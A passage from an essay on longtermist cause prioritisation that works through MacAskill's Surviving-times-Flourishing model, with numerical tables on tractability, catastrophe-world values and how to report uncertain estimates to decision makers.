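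Y does better than X in every row, so if the two actions cost the same and a foundation can afford only one, it can choose Y without deciding which standard is right. Whether X is worth doing at all depends on how much weight suffering gets. If suffering counts more than 2.5 times as much as happiness, World B is worse than an empty world, so X does harm. The average answers that Caviola and colleagues got from the public include weights both above and below 2.5. Y does good at any weight, because World A has both more happiness and less suffering than World C.

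Y's lead on total welfare depends on World B's low value in the invented table. If World B had 500 units of happiness instead of 10, X would gain 4.96 and beat Y. The lead also depends on both actions moving the same amount of probability. Suppose the money that buys one percentage point of Y would buy 20 points of X. Y still wins on total welfare, by 4.15 to 1.2, but X wins for people alive now, by 8 to 4.

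### Surviving and Flourishing

Few people who work on AI risk list separate worlds and value each one. A common shortcut is to reduce the whole set to two numbers. *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (MacAskill 2026, written with Phil Trammell) defines Surviving (*S*) as the probability that humanity reaches 2100 without being locked into a future of almost no value. Flourishing (*F*) is the expected value of the future if humanity survives in this sense. On the essay's scale from extinction (0) to the best feasible future (1), "almost no value" means within 0.001 of zero.

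The expected value of the future has two parts:

EV = *S* × (value if we survive) + (1 − *S*) × (value if we don't)

The second part is close to zero by definition. Civilisation also has to survive later centuries, but MacAskill assumes that nothing people do now affects the chance of that. It then multiplies the value of every option by the same constant and makes no difference to which is best. What remains is

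EV ≈ *S* × *F*

MacAskill illustrates this with Surviving at 80% and Flourishing at 10%, which he says is close to his own view. The future is then worth 0.8 × 0.1 = 8% of the value of the best feasible future. Removing all risk of catastrophe would raise this to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Perfecting Flourishing would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Raising Flourishing from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing all risk of catastrophe.

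For other numbers, the ratio between the two gains is

*S*(1 − *F*) / ((1 − *S*)*F*)

This is greater than 1 whenever *S* is greater than *F*. The table shows how many times larger the gain from perfecting Flourishing is than the gain from removing all risk.

| | *F* = 1% | *F* = 10% | *F* = 50% | *F* = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ***S* = 10%** | 11 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| ***S* = 50%** | 99 | 9 | 1 | 0.11 |
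| ***S* = 80%** | 396 | 36 | 4 | 0.44 |
| ***S* = 95%** | 1,881 | 171 | 19 | 2.1 |

These ratios compare the sizes of two problems. They don't yet show where an extra person or dollar would do more good, because nobody can perfect the future.

### From the size of a problem to a priority

MacAskill uses three factors to get from the size of a problem to its priority. Scale is the value of solving a given share of the problem. Tractability is the share that a given percentage increase in resources would solve. Neglectedness determines the percentage by which one more person increases those resources. If ten people work on a problem, one more adds 10%, but if a thousand do, one more adds 0.1%. Multiplying the three factors gives the good that one more person does.

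MacAskill guesses that Flourishing is 10 to 100 times as neglected as Surviving. Bentham's Bulldog, a blogger who works for Forethought, estimates in *The Case For Trying To Make Good Futures Better* (2026) that around ten people are specifically trying to secure a near-best long-term future, though others, such as campaigners for justice, may help without aiming to.

MacAskill expects the imbalance to last because most people badly want not to die. The US government values preventing one death at about $10 million. At that rate, Americans would pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that killed them all. Hardly anyone feels as strongly about putting distant galaxies to their best use. Tremlett objected in the written online discussion *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025) that officials designed the $10 million figure for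 much smaller decisions, and that the government would spend far more to free a few hostages. He is probably right that the trillion-dollar figure means little. But the argument requires only that people fear death more than they fear a mediocre far future.

MacAskill guesses that work on Flourishing is 10 to 100 times less tractable, which roughly cancels its advantage in neglectedness. He thinks its scale is about 100 times greater. Taken literally, these guesses make it about 100 times as high a priority, but he concludes only that the two are at least "in the same ballpark". That caution makes sense because his estimates of relative scale alone run from 1.9 to 9,801. Combining the extremes of all three factors makes Flourishing anything from a fifth as high a priority to almost 100,000 times as high.

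### Whether anyone can improve the futures that survive

MacAskill thinks the argument is most likely to fail on tractability. A company can pay for alignment research by itself, and a government can stockpile protective equipment, but improving the treatment of AI systems or the use of space usually takes laws and often treaties. People may also resist changes that disadvantage them, such as welfare rights for the AI systems they use. Some of the issues will arise only after AI has become far more capable, and that AI could make early work irrelevant. A new field also takes years to produce anything, and MacAskill accepts that the case is stronger if AI that matches human abilities is at least three years away.

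Mogensen raised a different worry in the symposium, that extinction is permanent but the effects of trying to change values or institutions may fade over the centuries. Bentham's Bulldog compares this to cave dwellers trying in vain to improve the far future. The reply is that AI may soon let people lock in their choices. For instance, it could enforce a constitution indefinitely or keep a ruler alive and in power. In the symposium, MacAskill said he considered such a lock-in this century quite a bit more likely than extinction, while Mogensen's first reaction was that extinction was at least as likely.

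Flourishing can remain the larger problem even if they don't agree. An improvement's expected gain is proportional to its chance of lasting. With Surviving at 80% and Flourishing at 10%, the two problems would be equally large if improvements to Flourishing had a 1 in 36 chance of lasting, or about 3%.

MacAskill also argues that tractability varies less than people think. If doubling the resources for a typical problem solves a tenth of it, a problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, for the same progress. He thinks few problems are that hard unless they are impossible or nobody has any idea how to start. But this argument is hard to reconcile with his own estimate that Flourishing is up to 100 times less tractable than Surviving. If Surviving is a typical problem, a problem 100 times less tractable would need a hundred doublings,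 or about 10³⁰ times the resources, for the same progress.

He relies more on precedent. About a decade ago, work on AI takeover seemed hopelessly speculative and almost no organisation did it, whereas dozens do now. A reader of Forethought's newsletter asked whether this had made anyone safer. The question is fair, because tractability depends on how much of the problem these organisations solve, and their number shows only that the field can put money and people to use.

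MacAskill writes in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) that the case depends on what concrete actions are available. He suggests requiring AI systems to refuse to help with coups, giving major new laws and treaties expiry dates, and delaying claims on resources in space. He expects many of his suggestions to turn out misguided or even harmful.

Many actions would improve both factors. *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* gives the examples of pausing AI development and protecting whistleblowers at AI companies, which would help against both extinction and totalitarianism. Preventing AI-enabled biological attacks, by contrast, mainly helps against extinction. In *jackva's quick takes*, jackva sees little use in debating the question because so few actions predictably improve one factor rather than the other.

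The model can still show where the benefit of such an action comes from. Suppose a pause raises Surviving from 80% to 82% and Flourishing from 10% to 10.5%. The value of the future rises from 0.080 to 0.0861. The change in Surviving alone would add 0.002, and the change in Flourishing alone would add 0.004. Whoever designs the pause should therefore care a good deal about how people use the extra time.

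Some actions improve one factor but worsen the other. On the same starting numbers, an action that raised Flourishing by one percentage point would be worth taking even if it increased the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 27%. Many people would refuse, and the model leaves out some of their reasons. MacAskill says that special obligations to people alive now generally favour Surviving, and he doesn't claim that people should always do whatever has the best long-term consequences.

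### Whether the two estimates are believable

In a comment on MacAskill's 2025 post *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival*, Seth Herd argued that a high estimate of Surviving is wishful thinking. In his experience, people become more pessimistic the longer they work on aligning AI. He thought motivated reasoning affects people more when they have considered fewer arguments. He acknowledged that people who already fear AI are more likely to enter the field, but thought many of them would have changed their minds by now if they were wrong.

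Selection could explain more of the pattern than Herd allows, because people who stop worrying may leave the field and stop being counted as experts. MacAskill's reply avoids the question of who is biased. He argues that Flourishing is the larger problem if it is 10% or less and the risk of catastrophe is below 90%, though he grants that the argument gets much weaker as the risk rises. At a 50% risk, the ratio falls from 36 to 9.

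In the symposium, Tyler John, an AI researcher and grantmaker, supposed an even higher risk, a 90% chance of extinction, and a default future only a thousandth as good as the best one. He thought aiming for the best future would then offer ten times the gain of preventing extinction, but he measured the two gains from different starting points. The formula gives a factor of about 111. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a global halt to AI development, replied that nobody can reach the best future without first aligning a superintelligence, which he doubts is possible. If he is right, perfecting Flourishing is impossible, however large the ratio.

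The estimate of Flourishing matters just as much. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe two ways Flourishing could be high. Near-best futures might be common enough for society to reach one without trying, or society might work out what is best and aim for it. Herd holds something like the second view. He thinks solving alignment would probably lead to near-optimal flourishing, since most people would favour it after enough thought. If Flourishing is 90% and Surviving is 80%, raising Surviving to 100% would do more than twice as much good as raising Flourishing to 100%.

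According to Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill once put Flourishing below 1%, raised it to nearly 10% after hearing new arguments, and then settled on 5–10%. With Surviving at 80%, raising Flourishing from 1% to 10% cuts the ratio from 396 to 36. Flourishing remains the larger problem across that range, but the drop could easily matter once tractability is included.

Even if both estimates are right, multiplying them can exaggerate the value of preventing a catastrophe, because a world at high risk is probably badly run in other ways too. MacAskill imagines that the world is equally likely to be well run, with Flourishing at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with Flourishing at 1% and a 38% risk. The averages are 10% and 20%, as before. But 95% of the catastrophes would happen in the badly run world, so the average future saved has Flourishing of only 1.9%.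 Removing all risk then adds about 0.004 instead of 0.02.

This reduction applies to actions that prevent the same share of catastrophes in both kinds of world. An action that lowered the risk by one percentage point in each kind of world would save futures worth 10% on average. MacAskill also mentions a possible effect in the other direction. If computers can do much more with the same hardware than people realise, an AI takeover is more likely, but the futures that avoid one could also be better.

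### What catastrophe worlds are worth

The two-factor model can assign catastrophes no value because of how it defines Surviving. If AI systems took over and built something valuable, that would count as survival. World F would also count as survival because its value is well below zero, which is why MacAskill places risks of vast suffering under Flourishing. He concedes that this division can be unintuitive. He considered dividing futures by whether humans control them, but found the boundary blurry and noted that futures without human control would still have some value, positive or negative.

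Adding a term deals with the second difficulty. Let *S* now be the probability of avoiding every catastrophe world, whatever its value, and let *C* be the average value of the catastrophe worlds (a number, not World C). The value of the future is then

EV = *SF* + (1 − *S*)*C*

Removing all risk replaces *C* with *F* in the cases where catastrophe would have happened, so the gain is (1 − *S*)(*F* − *C*). With *S* at 0.8 and *F* at 0.1:

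| Value of catastrophe worlds (*C*) | Gain from removing all risk |
|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 0.02 |
| 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0 |

Above 0.1, preventing catastrophe would make the future worse on average. The gain from perfecting Flourishing is 0.72 in every row.

A positive *C* is plausible if AI successors would live good lives, as in World D. In the symposium, MacAskill was at least 80% confident that an AI takeover would lead to many conscious AI systems. If futures with conscious AI systems were worth a little over 0.06 on average and the rest nothing, *C* would be about 0.05. David Manheim was surprised by this confidence, because systems without consciousness would probably be simpler to build and more useful. Even if MacAskill is right, *C* might not be positive, because conscious systems could have bad lives. If something other than AI, such as a pandemic, caused human extinction,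 MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that another species on Earth would eventually develop a civilisation.

*C* can be negative even if few catastrophes are terrible. If one in ten leads to a future as bad as the best feasible future is good, and the others are worth nothing, *C* is −0.1. *C* could also be negative without any suffering, because an AI that filled space with worthless structures would take resources that aliens might have used well. MacAskill thinks there is roughly an even chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe if no intelligent life from Earth did.

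People may be able to change *C* as well as the risk. Raising *C* from 0 to 0.1 would add 0.02, as much as removing all the risk. In the symposium, MacAskill listed improving AI-controlled futures as a separate aim from making human-controlled futures better or more likely. For example, giving AI systems good values could still help if humans lost control of them.

The extra term also guards against misleading results caused by how outcomes are classified. Suppose there is a 5% chance that all intelligent life from Earth dies out, a 15% chance of a worthless AI takeover, and an 80% chance of a future worth 0.1. If both disasters count as catastrophes, perfecting Flourishing is worth 36 times as much as removing all risk. If the takeover counts as survival because the AI systems still exist, Surviving rises to 95%, Flourishing falls to 8.4%, and the ratio rises to about 207, even though the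 worlds and their probabilities are the same. An action's value doesn't depend on these labels when it is calculated world by world, so the two factors are best used as a summary of that calculation.

### How to report the result

Because the values of worlds are so uncertain, a report to decision makers should give a range for each action's gain, rather than separate ranges for the two worlds being compared. Suppose a researcher thinks the happiness in Worlds A and C could be anywhere from half to twice the invented figures. Total welfare then ranges from 495 to 1,995 for World A and from 280 to 1,180 for World C. If the same uncertainty about human happiness applies to both worlds, their values rise and fall together, and Y's gain ranges from 2.15 to 8.15. The gain is positive throughout this range, even though the ranges for the two worlds overlap.

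The report should also show how far each important judgement would have to move to change the decision:

| Judgement | Figure used | What would change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of suffering | 1 | above 2.5, X does harm |
| Total welfare of World B | 6 | above 415, X beats Y |
| Probability X moves for each point Y moves | 1 | above 69, X beats Y on total welfare; above 10, for people alive now |
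| Flourishing, if Surviving is 80% | 10% | above 80%, Surviving is the larger problem |
| Value of catastrophe worlds | 0 | above 0.1, removing all risk does harm |

Readers can then check whether their own view is on the other side of any of these lines. MacAskill has changed his estimate of Flourishing, but all his estimates are far below 80%, so the changes don't affect which problem is larger. The sign of X is much less certain. In *Optimistic Longtermism and Suspicious Judgment Calls*, Buhler (2025) asks whether people should trust the judgement calls behind their belief that a bigger human future is better. For anyone who shares that doubt, the weight of suffering and the value of World B are the first things to examine.

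Percentages of the best feasible future also need explanation. In the 2026 *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse warned of a "missing mood" in this way of measuring. On a fussy view, a future worth 0.00001 sounds barren, yet it could be wildly better than life today. Listing World B's score next to the others would give readers a familiar comparison.

Sometimes a ranking is too unstable to guide a decision. Suppose an evaluator puts World B at 6 and, a few weeks later, at −2, with World E at 0 both times. X is worth 0.06 on her first answer and −0.02 on her second. Reporting the average of 0.02 would suggest that X does a little good, when her answers don't show whether it does good or harm. Her answers can still support Y if she is consistent about Worlds A and C.

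If two evaluators instead give stable answers on opposite sides of a threshold, the researcher should report a conditional result, such as that X does good according to anyone who gives suffering a weight below 2.5. Answers that vary widely in size but never change sign can still show that an action is worth taking if it requires no resources, but not how much to spend on it.

When a decision depends on one uncertain judgement, it may be worth settling that judgement first. Suppose someone thinks the right weight for suffering is equally likely to be 1.5 or 3, so that X gains 0.04 or loses 0.02, an average gain of 0.01. If she could find out the weight before deciding, she would choose X only when it does good, and the average would double to 0.02. If more thought won't settle the question in time, temporary measures are safer than permanent ones. For example, a treaty against building superintelligence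 could expire after 20 years unless governments renewed it, which would give them a chance to reconsider whether they want World B.
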